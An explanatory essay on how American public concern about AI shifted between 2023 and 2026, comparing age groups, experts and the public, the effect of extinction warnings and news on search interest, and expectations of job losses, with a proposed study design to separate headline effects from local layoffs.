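Overall concern among Americans has hardly changed since 2023, because a rise among younger adults offset a fall among older ones. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The youngest adults went from being the least concerned age group to being more concerned than the 50 to 64 group.

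If the same national news had been driving everyone's opinion, the two age groups should have moved in the same direction. They may have been getting different news, since young people rely more on social media. They also face different risks from AI. A 24-year-old looking for a first office job is in a weaker position than a 58-year-old who expects to retire before AI can replace her.

Americans in every age group have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share rose most among people under 30, from 61% to 73%, and only from 69% to 72% among people aged 50 to 64. But the older group became less concerned about AI overall in the same two years, so people can expect more job losses without becoming more worried about AI in general.

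Everyday experience with AI hasn't reassured the public as a whole. Gottfried and colleagues report that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that people under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

### Comparing the rise with the gap

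In 2024, 47% of the experts Pew surveyed and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI, a gap of 36 points. Around 38% of the experts chose neither "more excited" nor "more concerned", which leaves about 15% who were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public, a gap of about the same size.

If the experts' views hadn't changed since 2021, most of the gap between them and the public would be older than ChatGPT. The gap on concern would have grown by 14 points, from 22 in 2021 (37 minus 15) to 36 in 2024, so about two-fifths of it would be new. The gap on excitement, also 36 points in 2024, would have grown by only seven, because public excitement fell from 18% to 11%.

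News could have contributed more than the 14 or 15 points, for three reasons. The 37% who were already more concerned in 2021 had been reading about AI and watching films about it for years, and some of their concern may have come from that. Other influences may also have reduced concern. If using chatbots made the public five points less concerned, for example, everything else must have made it about 20 points more concerned to produce a rise of 15. The experts' views may have changed too. If news of ChatGPT's success made them more hopeful while it worried everyone else, it widened the gap by more than the public's change alone.

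The rise isn't a minimum estimate of the effect of news either, because news might have contributed very little if people mostly heard about ChatGPT from colleagues and children. Pew first surveyed the experts in 2024, so there are no earlier figures to show how their answers changed.

### Extinction warnings and public interest

Warnings of extinction were prominent in news coverage in 2023, after company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that these warnings led few people to take an interest in regulating AI. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the release of the statement and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine.

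Searches are a limited measure of interest, because a person can want stricter laws without searching for them. Charts of search trends also usually show each month relative to the busiest one, so a big peak in 2025 could make a smaller rise in 2023 look like no change.

Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of agenda-setting, in which two and a half years of heavy coverage should have moved AI up the list. However, some people who chose unemployment may have been thinking of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues want AI to matter to voters, so they were probably hoping for a higher ranking.

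The researchers offer two psychological explanations besides the avoidance of thoughts about death. People underestimate how quickly something can grow if it keeps doubling, and they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot, but has nothing in her experience to compare with the end of humanity. When the researchers tested messages, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best.

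The searches after Adam Raine's death are a fairly clear sign that news can raise interest in AI policy. Hardly anyone knew the family, so the people who searched must have heard about the case through the news or from someone who had. Unlike warnings of extinction, the story had the advantages of being about one identifiable person and a harm that had already happened.

According to Roser's figures, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and just over half of that group were very concerned. Yet few people seem to look for information about the danger.

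### Opinion in late 2026

Strong enthusiasm for AI is rare in the United States. In the latest of the five surveys that Roser compares, an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In both a Gallup survey from May and Pew's survey, only 9% gave the positive answer.

Americans are more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves than on society. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. The figures for its effect on them personally were 31% and 23%. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI had risen from 62% in 2024 to 67%.

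Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, based on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. The index stood at 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, meaning negative views outweighed positive ones. Of its six measures, only economic growth had a positive result. People who expected AI to speed up growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points, but people who expected it to create more jobs were outnumbered by 30.4 points.

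The answers fit a specific belief, that companies will produce more with fewer workers, better than they fit a general pessimism about AI caused by bad headlines, which should have made people pessimistic about growth too. Some executives have predicted in the news that companies will increase output with fewer workers, but anyone whose employer has bought AI tools and stopped hiring could reach the same conclusion.

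### Headlines or layoffs

Fear of job loss could come from headlines about AI or from what people see happening to jobs. Calmer coverage would reduce the fear only if the headlines were causing it.

The rise among young adults suggests that real experience plays a part. Berkowitz cites an August 2026 survey in which more than a quarter of young adults had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. LEAP's figures also show that the share of beginners among new hires at the leading technology companies has halved since 2023, which young people would notice first.

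But many people can know someone who lost a job to AI even if few jobs are lost. If everyone knows 50 other people and the losses fall at random, about six losses per thousand people are enough for a quarter of the population to know someone affected. People may also blame AI for a layoff because their employer did, or because they had been reading about AI. And young adults hear more about AI than older people do, according to the Annenberg survey, so news coverage could also explain the age difference.

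Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs made headlines in late May 2025, and Pew asked Americans about their excitement and concern over AI in June. Overall concern was 50%, a point lower than in 2024. Concern among people under 30 had risen by eight points over the year, but some of that rise may have come before the forecast, and Pew didn't publish a 2025 answer to its question about whether AI will lead to fewer jobs. The poll suggests that one very prominent warning didn't alarm the country as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how the warning affected the people who had most reason to take it personally.

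A better test would use the fact that national headlines reach everyone while layoffs happen in particular places. Imagine two similar towns. In one, a call centre replaces 500 workers with AI, and in the other nothing happens. If the share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rises by nine points in the first town and six in the second, then

effect of local layoffs = 9 − 6 = 3 points

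The six points common to both towns would have to come from something they share, such as national news or people in both towns trying the same new chatbot. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask the same people several times what they read, whether they use AI and what is happening at their workplace. They could then check whether fear rises among people who read about layoffs but don't see any, and among people who see layoffs but don't follow the news.

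Such a study would need official figures on employment by occupation and area, and a monthly count of stories about AI and jobs. Companies' explanations for layoffs wouldn't be enough. A manager might blame AI for cuts she would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales.

Counting layoffs would also miss people whom companies never hired. Dana's accounting firm has cut trainee hiring, but nobody there has lost a job, so the cut wouldn't appear in the layoff figures and probably wouldn't appear in a newspaper. The researchers would need data on vacancies and new hires as well, especially for entry-level work.
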